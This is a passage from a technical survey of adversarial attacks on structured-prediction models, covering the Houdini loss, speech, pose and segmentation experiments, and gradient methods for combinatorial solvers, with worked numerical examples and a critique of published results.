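Each step raises the target's score and lowers that of its competitor, the decoder's current output, which may change during the attack. The task loss stays above zero until the decoder returns the target or something equally good, so the attacker doesn't need to supply a competitor.

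The weakness here is that an arbitrary target sentence starts with a far lower score than the transcript the model currently scores highest. If the gap is 6, the exponential makes the gradient factor as tiny as it is at a margin of 6 in an untargeted attack.

### How much the task loss shapes the attack

Cisse and colleagues present Houdini as an attack tailored to the task loss. But the gradient formula shows that when each output has a single score and the competitor is fixed, the task loss only multiplies the whole gradient by a positive number, which changes its length but not its direction. The paper doesn't discuss this.

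Suppose the input has three features and the bracket in the gradient formula is (1, −1, 0.5). With a margin of 0.5 and a task loss of 0.4, the gradient is (0.141, −0.141, 0.070). With a task loss of 1, it is (0.352, −0.352, 0.176). In both cases, the fast gradient sign method moves the features up, down and up by the same amount, and dividing the gradient by its length gives the same step. With either method, the attacker could replace the word error rate with the character error rate, or with the constant 1, and get the same adversarial example.

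The bell curve cancels for the same reason. Any smooth loss that rises as the margin falls produces the same steps, so under these conditions Houdini is equivalent to minimising the margin against one chosen competitor.

The measure can still influence the direction through the choice of competitor. In the earlier example, "turn the light off" (25% word error rate) scored 0.5 below the correct text, and "burn a light of" (100%) scored 0.8 below it. An attacker who always takes the second-highest scorer would pick "turn the light off" whatever the measure is. Their Houdini losses are 0.077 and 0.212 respectively, so an attacker who compared these losses would pick the more harmful "burn a light of". Cisse and colleagues don't describe such a comparison.

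If the attacker adds up several Houdini terms, the measure also sets their relative weights. With one term for each of these two competitors, the gradient factor is 0.290 for "burn a light of" and 0.088 for the other, a ratio of 3.3. Cross-entropy would weight the competitors in proportion to their probabilities, giving "burn a light of" only 0.74 times the weight of the other.

An attacker could similarly use one term per pixel in segmentation. In the earlier map of pedestrian and road pixels, weighting each term by its pixel's effect on the mIoU would give a pedestrian pixel almost twice the weight of a road pixel. The paper does not describe such weights.

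Two of the conference reviewers of the paper by Cisse and colleagues raised a related doubt. One thought the tables of image results showed Houdini performing similarly to the losses it was compared with, and asked for clarification. The other saw a clear benefit in speech but no large difference on images, and called the notation confusing and sometimes contradictory.

Later summaries are less critical. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) repeats that Houdini is tailored to task losses, and *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes it similarly when listing surrogates for segmentation attacks. Wiyatno and colleagues write out the full gradient, including the task loss factor, but then suggest using it in the fast gradient sign method, which discards that factor.

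### Pose estimation

The pose experiment shows most clearly how the measure affects the direction of the attack. Cisse and colleagues chose the highest-scoring position outside the PCKh limit of half a head size as the competitor.

Suppose the limit is 20 pixels, and the heat map for the left elbow has a secondary peak 12 pixels from the true position and a lower one 35 pixels away, at the right elbow. The attack raises the peak at 35 pixels, because a prediction 12 pixels off would still count as correct.

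The experiment attacked an Hourglass network on the 3,000 validation images of MPII, a collection of photographs of people. Each step moved a fixed length of 0.1 along the gradient, and the paper mentions no perturbation budget. The network got 89.4% of keypoints right before the attack, 0.57% after 100 steps with Houdini, and 24.12% after 100 steps with the mean squared error used in training.

In their preprint, Cisse and colleagues add that the squared-error attack did not reach a similar level even after 300 steps. They also describe the wrong poses as plausible overall. The network misplaced joints, confused left and right limbs, and combined joints from several people, all common mistakes for pose estimators on ordinary images.

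The survey *Vision-Based Human Pose Estimation via Deep Learning* (2023) cites the drop from 89.4 to 0.57 as evidence that pose networks are fragile. The figure for squared error is just as informative, because an evaluator who had tried only that loss would have concluded that the network still finds almost a quarter of the joints under attack.

Squared error is a weak baseline because an attack can raise it without moving the peak of a heat map. Unlike squared error, Houdini uses a margin and chooses the competitor according to the PCKh limit. Cisse and colleagues did not test a plain margin loss with the same competitor. By the formula, that loss would give the same normalised steps as Houdini if each pose has one score.

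If the attacker instead adds up one term per joint, the bell curve determines how much each joint counts. The gradient factor is 0.391 for a joint with a margin of 0.2 and 0.054 for one with a margin of 2, so the attack concentrates on joints that are nearly undecided and puts little weight on those whose predictions are already far wrong. The paper does not explain how the joints were combined, but Wiyatno and colleagues describe the score as the product of the confidences of all the keypoints, which would be a single score.

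In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), Shah, Jain and colleagues carried out the most detailed follow-up study of pose models. They call the Houdini paper the closest earlier work but say it lacks an in-depth analysis of pose systems. They found pose models relatively robust compared with classifiers and segmentation networks, and single-step attacks surprisingly ineffective. Hips and the joints below them were the easiest to displace, and the head and neck the hardest. The Houdini attack made its pose model fail almost completely, but it took many steps without a stated budget, so the result is little evidence of what a single small step can do.

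Cisse and colleagues also made targeted attacks that swapped the poses the network predicted for two photographs. In one pair, the network predicted a horizontal pose for a standing person and a standing pose for a horizontal person. In the four examples they show, the predictions matched 87.5% or 100% of the target keypoints after 435 to 1,000 steps.

### Segmentation and the amount of noise

For segmentation, Cisse and colleagues attacked the Dilation10 network on the validation images of Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They compared Houdini with the training loss, per-pixel cross-entropy. They measured the noise as the square root of the average squared change to a pixel, and recorded it when the attack had halved the mIoU and again when it had converged or reached 300 steps. The figures for pose come from a table that is in the preprint but not in the conference version.

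| Attack | Point of comparison | Noise with the training loss | Noise with Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, untargeted | 50% PCKh | 0.0048 | 0.0037 |
| Pose, untargeted | End of attack | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| Pose, targeted | 50% PCKh | 0.0050 | 0.0049 |
| Pose, targeted | End of attack | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| Segmentation, untargeted | Half mIoU | 0.0037 | 0.0026 |
| Segmentation, untargeted | End of attack | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
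| Segmentation, targeted | Half mIoU | 0.0074 | 0.0054 |
| Segmentation, targeted | End of attack | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

Houdini needed about 30% less noise to halve the mIoU in the untargeted attack and 27% less in the targeted one. By the end, it used 19% less noise in the untargeted attack and no less in the targeted one. The final noise levels are also harder to compare because the table doesn't give the mIoU each attack had reached.

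Cisse and colleagues claim in their abstract that Houdini has a higher success rate and less perceptible noise in all cases, which is too strong for the targeted segmentation result. The reviewers' impression that the image results differ little fits the targeted rows and a second measure of visual similarity in the paper, on which all the attacks score above 0.99, but it does not fit the PCKh figures after 100 steps.

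For pose, the saving almost disappears at the halfway point of the targeted attack, possibly because the attacker chooses the output in advance. The PCKh limit would then no longer select the competitor, and squared error would be given the same target. For segmentation, however, the savings at the halfway point are similar with and without a target. The paper doesn't specify which competing map the untargeted segmentation attack promoted, so the role of the mIoU in that experiment is hard to judge.

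The targeted attacks could still impose very unusual outputs. Cisse and colleagues replaced the segmentation of one street scene with that of another, and used barely noticeable noise to make the network output the outline of a minion, a cartoon character. Xiao et al. (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, used Houdini to generate targeted examples on the driving datasets Cityscapes and BDD100K to test a detection method.

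### Speech recognition

Houdini's largest reported advantage over the training loss, relative to the damage done, is in speech recognition. The recogniser was trained with the CTC loss and took spectrograms as input, which show how much energy a recording has at each frequency over time. Cisse and colleagues attacked all 2,620 clips in the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. Without an attack, the word error rate was 12% and the character error rate was 1.5%.

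| Perturbation budget | WER with CTC | WER with Houdini | CER with CTC | CER with Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 9.3% | 12% |

At the smallest budget, Houdini raised the word error rate by 34.5 percentage points from the clean rate of 12%, while CTC raised it by 8. Houdini's resulting error rate was 2.3 times that of CTC. With a budget of 0.1, Houdini raised the error rate almost as much as CTC did with 0.3. In one attacked clip, the recogniser transcribed "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" as "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir". This output has six word errors against the six words in the correct transcript, a rate of 100%, even though "great" was transcribed correctly.

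The two error rates are hard to reconcile, however. One wrong character can cause at most two word errors, by splitting a word or joining two. English text has a little over five characters per word, counting the space, so a character error rate of 4.5% allows a word error rate of about 48% at most. The rate in the table is 46.5%. To reach that rate, almost every character error would have to split or join words, but most errors in the Francis Xavier example change letters. Cisse and colleagues may have calculated the two rates in different ways. The comparison between Houdini and CTC is unaffected if they used the same calculations for both attacks.

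### The same competitor for every clip

The competitor for every clip in this experiment was the phrase "Forty Two". Its word error rate is 100% if the correct text has two or more words and contains neither "forty" nor "two". A ten-word sentence, for example, gives two substitutions and eight deletions. The task-loss factor was therefore 1 for most clips, and it stayed constant for each clip throughout the attack.

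The word error rate is a constant factor in this experiment, so it cannot direct the attack or explain Houdini's advantage over CTC. The CTC attack only makes the correct text less probable, while Houdini also makes "Forty Two" more probable.

The extra term may well help. An attacker can raise the CTC loss without limit by making a single letter of the correct text very improbable, which may damage only one word. Raising the score of "Forty Two" tends to disturb the whole transcript, because the phrase has almost nothing in common with a typical sentence. The output in the published example is very different from "Forty Two", which suggests that the phrase served to spread the damage and was never a realistic output.

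This explanation is untested. Cisse and colleagues report no untargeted run with a different competitor, with the word-error factor removed, or with a loss that subtracts the CTC loss of "Forty Two" from that of the correct text. The last would be the most informative, because its gradient has the same direction as Houdini's when the scores are log-probabilities. They also state that Houdini needs only one forward and one backward pass to generate an adversarial example, which suggests a single step. If that step uses only the sign of the gradient, the two attacks would be identical.

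It is also unclear whether the experiments used probabilities or their logarithms as scores. The paper defines a transcript's score as the sum over all CTC paths that produce it, which is a probability, and does not mention a logarithm. For a long recording, the probability of "Forty Two" is practically zero, and so is its gradient. If the experiments used probabilities, Houdini would only lower the probability of the correct text and take nearly the same sign step as CTC. The large difference between Houdini and CTC in the table suggests that they used logarithms.

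But in that case "Forty Two" would usually score far more than 15 below the correct text, and 32-bit arithmetic already rounds the gradient factor to zero at a gap of 15. An implementation would have to rescale the scores or omit the factor.

### Listening tests and transfer

Cisse and colleagues tested whether people could hear the changes in 100 adversarial clips. Each listener heard the original and adversarial versions in random order, then heard one of them again and had to identify which it was. At least nine people judged each clip. They were right 53.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper repeats this figure for the smallest budget, 0.05, so the result does not show that listeners would miss the noise at 0.3, where the word error rate was 96.1%.

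The paper concludes that the difference is not statistically significant but reports no test. If the 900 judgements were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, only about 2.5% of the time. Judgements of the same clip or by the same listener are not fully independent, so this figure is less reliable. The noise was evidently hard to hear, but the result does not rule out a small audible difference.

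One conference reviewer also heard buzzing in the audio files and attributed it to converting spectrograms back into sound. The paper does not specify whether the unaltered clips went through the same conversion. If they did, the buzzing in both versions might have made the adversarial noise harder to notice.

In a black-box test, Cisse and colleagues took adversarial clips made to fool their own recogniser and played them to an Android phone running Google Voice. For a clip whose correct text began "Her bearing was graceful", Google Voice transcribed "the bearing was graceful" from the original and "Mary was grateful" from the adversarial version. Calculated from the two published examples, the word error rate rises from 12% to 65% in one and from 20% to 80% in the other. These examples show that transfer is possible, but the paper gives no success rate over a larger set and no comparison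 with clips made using CTC. Akhtar and Mian list Houdini as a black-box attack in their table of methods, but the attacker needs the gradients of some model to create the clips.

### Targeted speech attacks

Cisse and colleagues had much less success making the recogniser return a chosen sentence. The output moved towards the target when the target sounded similar to the original, but when it sounded very different, the output was wrong without necessarily being close to the target. When the target for the Francis Xavier clip was "a green thank saint frenzier", the recogniser returned "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". They concluded that targeted attacks seem much harder on speech recognisers than on vision systems.

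Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, soon showed that targeted attacks on speech could succeed reliably. They minimised the ordinary CTC loss for the target transcription together with the size of the perturbation, for up to 5,000 steps. They chose ten wrong transcriptions at random as targets for each of 100 recordings, and the recogniser returned every target exactly. The two papers used different recognisers and different amounts of computation, so their results aren't a controlled comparison of the losses. Carlini and Wagner's result does show that an attacker who wants one exact transcription can succeed without using the word error rate. If the CTC loss for the target is low enough, a decoder that finds the most probable transcription will return the target.

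### Comparison with the probit loss

A conference reviewer asked how Houdini differs from the structured probit loss, which averages the task loss over random changes to the model's parameters, and whether Houdini's main advantage was speed. Cisse and colleagues compare the two losses in the published paper but not in the preprint. They attacked the speech recogniser with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and used 20 randomly altered copies of the model for the probit loss, which therefore took 20 times as much computation as Houdini.

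The probit attack caused a higher character error rate than Houdini (5.97% against 4.50%), but listeners could tell all of its adversarial clips from the originals, compared with 53.73% of Houdini's. Cisse and colleagues believe that the random changes to the parameters added something like white noise to the recordings. They dropped the probit loss for this reason and because it was computationally demanding.

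Unlike Houdini with a fixed competitor, the probit loss responds to the measure, because the altered copies can produce different transcripts with different error rates. This might explain its higher character error rate, but so might the louder noise. A run with a smaller probit budget, chosen to make the noise equally hard for listeners to hear, would have helped separate the two explanations, but Cisse and colleagues do not report one.

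## Other ways to obtain a gradient from a discrete loss

With a single fixed competitor, Houdini's task loss does not affect the direction of the attack. Researchers who train structured models had already found ways to choose the competitor using the task loss, or to smooth the loss with random noise. Their formulas usually give gradients with respect to the model's parameters. An attacker can adapt most of them by differentiating the same scores with respect to the input and increasing the loss instead of decreasing it.

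The papers that introduced these methods report using them only to train models. Cisse and colleagues later used one of them, the probit loss, to attack a speech recogniser. The formulas for the other methods show how an attack would proceed.

### Hinge and ramp losses

The structured hinge loss uses as its competitor c the candidate with the highest sum of score and task loss. Finding this candidate is called loss-augmented decoding. An attack follows the gradient ∇ₓg(x, c) − ∇ₓg(x, y) to raise the competitor's score and lower the correct output's. Each step requires one loss-augmented decoding.

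That decoding is fast only for some task losses. The Hamming loss is a sum over positions, so a program can add each position's penalty to that position's score and run the usual decoder. Keshet (2014), in *Optimizing the Measure of Performance*, a review of training losses, notes that the usual dynamic programming relies on this decomposition. For losses that don't decompose this way, such as the word error rate, the attacker needs a slower search or an approximation.

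A variant called the slack-scaled hinge loss multiplies the task loss by a margin term instead of adding the two. It takes the maximum over c of ℓ(c, y) · (1 − m), where m is the margin against c. This resembles Houdini with a straight line in place of the bell-curve probability, except that it compares all the candidates. In the earlier example, "turn the light off" trailed the correct text by 0.5 and "burn a light of" trailed it by 0.8. The products are 0.125 and 0.2, so the loss selects the second transcript, which is more harmful.

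Both hinge losses keep pushing down the correct output even after something else has overtaken it. Suppose the correct text scores 5.0, "turn the light off" 5.3 and "burn a light of" 5.1. The decoder returns "turn the light off", with a word error rate of 25%. To reach 100%, the attacker has to lower that transcript relative to "burn a light of", but the hinge gradient lowers the correct text. The structured ramp loss corrects this by subtracting the score of the current output:

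R = max over c of [ g(x, c) + ℓ(c, y) ] − max over c of g(x, c)

Here R = 6.1 − 5.3 = 0.8, and its gradient raises the score of "burn a light of" and lowers that of "turn the light off". Each step requires a second decoding. R never exceeds the largest possible task loss, but it is still an upper bound on the actual task loss. If "burn a light of" scored 4.99 and the correct text 5.0, R would be 0.99 even though there was no error.

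The ramp loss also has zero gradient when the scores are far apart. If the correct text scores more than 1 above every other text, adding a word error rate of at most 1 does not change which text scores highest. Both decodings then return the same text, and the two terms of the gradient cancel.

Keshet also describes a version that subtracts the task loss inside the search:

R′ = max over c of g(x, c) − max over c of [ g(x, c) − ℓ(c, y) ]

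R′ never exceeds the task loss, so it gives the attacker a lower bound, which the hinge and ramp losses do not. But as with Houdini's published definition, its gradient is zero while the output is correct.

### Direct loss minimisation

McAllester, Hazan and Keshet (2010), in *Direct Loss Minimization for Structured Prediction*, put a weight λ on the added task loss. They decode once normally, to get ŷ, and once with the task loss added, to get the candidate c that maximises g(x, c) + λℓ(c, y). Their theorem concerns models whose scores are linear in the parameters w:

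∇ E[ℓ(ŷ, y)] = limit as λ → 0 of (1/λ) · E[ ∇g(x, c) − ∇g(x, ŷ) ]

All gradients here are with respect to w, and E is the average over the data distribution. The left side is the gradient of the true average task loss, even though the task loss on a single input has zero gradient almost everywhere.

Averaging over inputs makes this possible. Suppose there are two outputs, the wrong one has a task loss of 1, and the inputs' margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.01, the added loss changes the decoder's choice for 1% of inputs, and dividing by λ multiplies each of their contributions by 100. With λ = 0.001, a tenth as many inputs each contribute ten times as much, so the average approaches a non-zero value as λ shrinks.

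An attacker has only one input, and with λ = 0.01 that input contributes nothing unless it is already within 0.01 of an error. The attacker therefore has to use a larger λ, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. With λ = 1, the step is the same as the ramp loss step.

Even in training, McAllester and colleagues used λ = 1.1 rather than a tiny value. They were training a system to locate the boundaries between speech sounds in a recording, and chose λ by its results on 100 held-out recordings. The system placed 86.0% of boundaries within 10 milliseconds of the correct position, compared with 80.0% and 79.3% for two earlier systems. When they trained it on a related measure, the average error beyond 10 milliseconds, it still placed 85.7% within 10 milliseconds, so matching the training loss exactly to the test measure accounted for little of the improvement.

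Cisse and colleagues call the method extremely sensitive to λ and cite this, along with the two decodings, as a reason for proposing Houdini. In training, McAllester and colleagues got better results by subtracting the task loss, which moves the model towards a better output. But an attacker starting from a correct output has no better output to find, so only the version that adds the task loss works.

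### Probit loss and expected task loss

The structured probit loss needs no loss-augmented decoding. It adds a random vector z, drawn from the standard normal distribution, to the model's parameters w and averages the task loss of the resulting outputs:

P(w) = E[ ℓ(ŷ with parameters w + z, y) ]

Its gradient with respect to w is

∇P(w) = E[ z · ℓ(ŷ with parameters w + z, y) ]

The sign is positive because noise that leads to large losses points towards worse parameters. The formula uses only the values of the task loss, so the loss does not need to decompose.

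In a one-parameter example, w = 0.5 and the model incurs a task loss of 1 whenever the parameter falls below zero. The probit loss is the probability that the standard normal noise z is below −0.5, which is 0.3085, and its gradient is −0.352. At a margin of 0.5, Houdini's probability is also 0.3085, and its bell-curve height is 0.352, which matches the gradient except for the sign.

In a real model, the attacker has to estimate these numbers by decoding once for each sample of z. The estimate of −0.352 has a standard error of 0.13 with 20 samples and 0.02 with 1,000. The estimate gets much worse as parameters are added. If the model had a million more parameters with no effect on the output, an estimate from 20 samples would still give each of them a random gradient of about 0.12 in size. Together, these would form a vector of length 124, about 350 times as long as the true gradient. Cisse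 and colleagues say each step requires hundreds to thousands of decodings, although their own comparison used 20.

The formula gives the gradient with respect to the parameters, but the attacker needs the gradient with respect to the input. Adding the noise to the scores instead solves this, because backpropagation can carry a gradient from the scores to the input.

Another smooth loss is the expected task loss of a candidate drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. Keshet calls it the structured logit loss and describes its use in training. Its gradient with respect to a candidate's score is the candidate's probability times the amount by which its task loss exceeds the average. For scores of 5.0, 4.5 and 4.2, the probabilities are 0.49 for the correct text, 0.30 for "turn the light off" and 0.22 for "burn a light of", and the average loss is 0.29. The gradients are −0.142,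 −0.012 and +0.155.

An attack on this loss would therefore raise the probability of only the worst transcript and slightly lower that of the mild one, while an attack on cross-entropy would raise both. However, the gradient is almost zero when the correct text has nearly all the probability. The sum over candidates also requires sampling or a dynamic program when there are too many to list.

### Differentiating through a solver

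Some models contain a conventional solver for a combinatorial problem. For example, a network might predict the travel time of each road from an aerial image and pass these times to a shortest-path solver. Small changes to the times don't change the chosen path, so backpropagation stops at the solver.

Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, obtain a gradient with one extra call to the solver. Their method applies to solvers that minimise a linear cost w · y. In the shortest-path example, w lists the road times, and y has a 1 for each road on the path and a 0 for every other road. The solver first returns a path y. The method then multiplies the gradient of the loss with respect to y by λ and adds the result to the road times. Given these new times, the solver returns a second path y′. Backpropagation then passes (y′ − y)/λ to the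 network as the gradient. This is the exact gradient of a continuous function that connects the flat steps of the original loss.

An attacker wants a path with a higher loss, so they must subtract the loss term from the times instead of adding it. The gradient for increasing the loss is then (y − y′)/λ. For example, suppose there are three separate routes between two towns. The network predicts a time for each route, and the loss is the actual delay for a driver who takes the chosen one.

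| Route | Predicted time | Actual delay | Adjusted time, λ = 0.1 | Adjusted time, λ = 0.4 | Adjusted time, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 11 | 4 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 7 |
| C | 14 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 4 |

The solver initially returns A, which is correct. With λ = 0.1 it returns A again, and the gradient is zero. With λ = 0.4 it returns B, and the gradient for the three times is (2.5, −2.5, 0), so the attack makes A look slower and B look faster. With λ = 1 it returns C, and the gradient is (1, 0, −1).

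The better value of λ depends on the perturbation budget. Suppose the largest allowed change to the image can shift each predicted time by 0.9 minutes. With λ = 0.4, the attacker can bring A to 10.9 and B to 10.1, which causes a delay of 4 minutes. With λ = 1, the times become 10.9, 11 and 13.1, and the solver still returns A.

If the attacker can shift each time by 3.5 minutes, λ = 1 gives 13.5, 11 and 10.5, so the solver returns C and the driver loses 10 minutes. With λ = 0.4, the attack stops at B, because the extra 6 minutes of delay on C lower its adjusted time by only 2.4 minutes relative to B, and their predicted times differ by at least 3 minutes. An attacker would therefore have to try several values of λ.

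Vlastelica and colleagues acknowledge that the update had already appeared in work on direct loss minimisation, but only for λ close to zero. They add the continuous function behind it and an argument for using large values of λ. Their experiments used values between 10 and 20. On maps of 12 × 12 tiles, a network with a built-in shortest-path solver found an optimal path for 96.0% of test images, compared with 23.0% for an ordinary network. On 30 × 30 maps, the figures were 94.0% and 0%.

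The method needs a loss with a useful derivative with respect to y, such as the Hamming loss, and replaces any other loss with a linear approximation. It is therefore poorly suited to the word error rate, which has no natural derivative with respect to a transcript. Its guarantees also don't hold for approximate solvers, although training with one still worked. *Optimizing Rank-based Metrics with Blackbox Differentiation* (2019) applies the same method to sorting, again to train models.

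### Perturbed optimisers

Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, add random noise to the solver's input and average the solutions. With normal noise Z and a noise level σ, the averaged solution and its derivative are

ȳ(w) = E[ y(w + σZ) ]  and  ∂ȳ/∂w = E[ y(w + σZ) · Zᵀ ] / σ

The solver runs once for each noise sample, and the runs can happen in parallel. In the example with three routes and σ = 1, one sample might be (0.9, −0.6, 0.2). The times become 10.9, 10.4 and 14.2, so the solver returns B, and the delay is 4. This sample contributes 4 × (0.9, −0.6, 0.2) = (3.6, −2.4, 0.8) to the gradient of the expected delay. Over many samples, the average contribution is a direction that slows A and speeds up B.

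With σ = 1, the solver picks A in 76% of samples, B in 24% and C in only 0.06%. An attacker would need about 1,600 samples to see C, the most harmful route, once. With σ = 4, the shares are 50%, 37% and 13%, and the expected delay is 2.8 minutes, although the solver still returns A when there is no noise. At much higher noise levels, the three routes become almost equally likely whatever the network predicts. Berthet and colleagues observed the same trade-off in training, where very high and very low noise both gave worse results.

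They needed only one noise sample per training image in their shortest-path experiment, because training averages over thousands of images. An attack on one image can average only over samples and steps. The loss in their experiments compared the averaged solution with the correct one and included no separate task loss. An attacker targeting a particular measure would need the derivative above, or the average of task loss times noise, as in the probit loss. Perturbed optimisers are still used for training, and *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) examines them for models that learn from the decisions their predictions lead to.

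### Attacks on neural solvers

In other systems, a neural network replaces the conventional solver. An attacker who changes the network's input also changes the problem, so the old answer may no longer be correct. Solving each new problem would be too slow for large instances. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by allowing only changes after which the correct answer is still known.

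One of their problems is satisfiability (SAT), which means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause needs at least one true entry. For example, "(a or b) and (not a or c)" is true when a and c are true and b is false. The attacker may add or remove entries as long as each clause keeps one that is true under this assignment. Removing "b" and "not a" leaves "(a) and (c)", which the same assignment satisfies.

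In an unsatisfiable formula, the attacker may remove entries from clauses as long as no clause becomes empty, since this only makes the clauses harder to satisfy. The attacker may also add or change clauses as long as an unsatisfiable subset remains.

Geisler and colleagues attacked NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. They gave each entry in the formula a weight between 0 and 1, so that it could be partly present, and ran PGD on the weights. They then used the resulting weights to sample a formula in which each entry was either present or absent. The attacks could change up to 5% of the entries, except the one that adds clauses, which could add up to 25% more.

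| Variables in the formula | Accuracy without attack | Random changes | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 | 89.1% | 86.4% | 50.0% |
| 50–100 | 81.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |

Half of the formulas are satisfiable, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy on satisfiable formulas fell below 20% under attack, and changing 0.2% of the entries was enough to bring it below 50%, while unsatisfiable formulas were much harder to attack. Further training on adversarial formulas raised the accuracy under attack only to 54.0% and 44.4%.

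The other problem is the travelling salesman problem (TSP), which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The attacker starts with a known shortest trip and adds a city Z between two neighbouring stops P and Q. The detour costs

d(P, Z) + d(Z, Q) − d(P, Q)

If the detour to Z would be longer between every other pair of cities, the extended trip is the shortest one. Any trip that visits Z between a different pair consists of a trip through the original cities, which is at least as long as the old optimum, plus a longer detour.

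For example, the shortest round trip through the corners of a square with sides of length 1 has length 4. A new city 0.1 outside the middle of one side adds a detour of 0.02 if it is visited between that side's two corners, and at least 0.30 between any other pair of corners. The new optimum is therefore 4.02, which can be calculated without running a solver.

Geisler and colleagues added five cities to each travelling salesman instance. A network that judges whether a trip below a given length exists then failed on most instances where such a trip existed. They also attacked ConvTSP, a network that assigns a probability to each connection between cities. A search then uses these probabilities to build a trip. The natural task loss is the optimality gap, the percentage by which the trip exceeds the shortest one. Geisler and colleagues found it hard to backpropagate through the search, so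 they maximised the cross-entropy over the connections instead.

For instances with 20 original cities, this attack pushed the gap above 2%. A simple hand-written rule has a gap of 2.3% on unaltered instances, so the damage to the trip length was modest. But cross-entropy counts wrong connections regardless of how much length they add, so an attack on the gap itself might do more damage. Perturbed optimisers could supply a gradient for such an attack because they need only the output of the search, but Geisler and colleagues did not test them.

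*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) extends this line of work to solvers with several objectives. It also describes a method by Lu and colleagues that uses a bound on the optimal cost instead of its exact value. The attacker lowers some of the costs, which cannot raise the optimal cost. For example, if the shortest trip originally had length 100, the shortest trip after the attacker shortens some roads has length at most 100. If the network then returns a trip of length 108, that trip is at least 8% too long.

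## Segmentation: attacking a metric computed over many pixels and images

A segmentation model's decoder takes the highest-scoring class at each pixel, so it needs no search. The model is difficult to attack because one perturbation has to change the labels of 100,000 or more pixels at once. The usual measure, mIoU, also pools the pixel counts of all the test images, so how much an error in one image lowers the score depends on the errors in the others.

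### Pixels that are already wrong

The obvious attack runs PGD on the training loss, which sums the cross-entropies of all the pixels. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, explain that this objective is a poor one because the pixels that the model already gets most wrong have the most influence on the next step. The gradient of a pixel's cross-entropy with respect to the true class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability that the model gives the true class, so the gradient's size grows as p falls.

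Suppose one pixel has p = 0.9 and another has p = 0.01. The first is still classified correctly, so the attacker needs to flip it, but the gradient for its true class's score is only −0.1. The second is already misclassified, yet its gradient is −0.99, about ten times as large. If an image has 10,000 pixels like the first and 90,000 like the second, the misclassified pixels account for about 99% of the total gradient magnitude.

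In classification, each image has a single loss, so the size of the gradient does not matter to an attacker who uses only its sign. In segmentation, the attacker takes the sign of a sum of gradients over pixels, so the relative sizes of those gradients determine the direction of the step. A step can therefore slightly increase the loss on thousands of pixels that are already misclassified while the correctly classified pixels stay correct.

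### Four ways to reweight the pixels

SegPGD, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2022, multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by a weight that depends on whether the pixel is currently correct. At step t of T, the weights are

1 − λ for correct pixels and λ for wrong ones, with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

At the first step, only correctly classified pixels contribute to the loss. The weights on correct and misclassified pixels then converge until both are about one half, so that later steps don't make misclassified pixels correct again while flipping new ones.

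CosPGD, which Agnihotri and Keuper introduced in 2023, uses a continuous weight instead. In the form that Croce and colleagues give, the loss for a pixel with class scores u and true class y is

( σ(u_y) / ‖σ(u)‖ ) · cross-entropy

The function σ maps each score to the range from 0 to 1, and ‖σ(u)‖ is the Euclidean length of the resulting list. The weight is the cosine similarity between this list and the correct answer, and it is small for a pixel that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

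Croce and colleagues propose two further losses. Masked cross-entropy drops every pixel that is currently wrong:

cross-entropy if the pixel is correct, and 0 otherwise

Their other loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the two distributions are the model's prediction q and the correct answer e, which gives the true class probability 1:

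JS = ½ KL(q, m) + ½ KL(e, m), where m is the average of q and e

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Cross-entropy can grow without limit, but JS is never more than log 2. Its gradient with respect to the scores is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

½ · p · log((1 + p)/p)

This factor goes to zero as p does, so the influence of a lost pixel fades without a mask.

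The table applies these formulas to the two example pixels. Each entry is the size of the gradient for the true class's score. The CosPGD row assumes two classes with opposite scores and treats the weight as fixed during each step.

| Loss | Correct pixel (p = 0.9) | Lost pixel (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.990 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.100 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.075 | 0.248 |
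| SegPGD, last step | 0.050 | 0.495 |
| CosPGD | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.034 | 0.023 |

SegPGD solves the problem only for about the first 18% of the steps. After that, the misclassified pixel again has more influence than the correct one, and by the end the ratio between their influences is the same as under plain cross-entropy. The Jensen-Shannon loss gives the correct pixel more influence throughout. Under this loss, a pixel has the most influence when p is about 0.3, so the attack concentrates on pixels whose classification is uncertain. The bell curve in Houdini would have a similar effect if an attacker used one term per pixel.

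Masking misclassified pixels out of the loss can make the attack oscillate, because the next step may make those pixels correct again. Croce and colleagues expect this to matter most when the perturbation budget is small and the misclassified pixels stay close to the decision boundary. With a large budget, these pixels are far from the boundary and seldom become correct again, so the mask does little harm and directs the whole step at the pixels that are still classified correctly.

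### Starting from a larger budget

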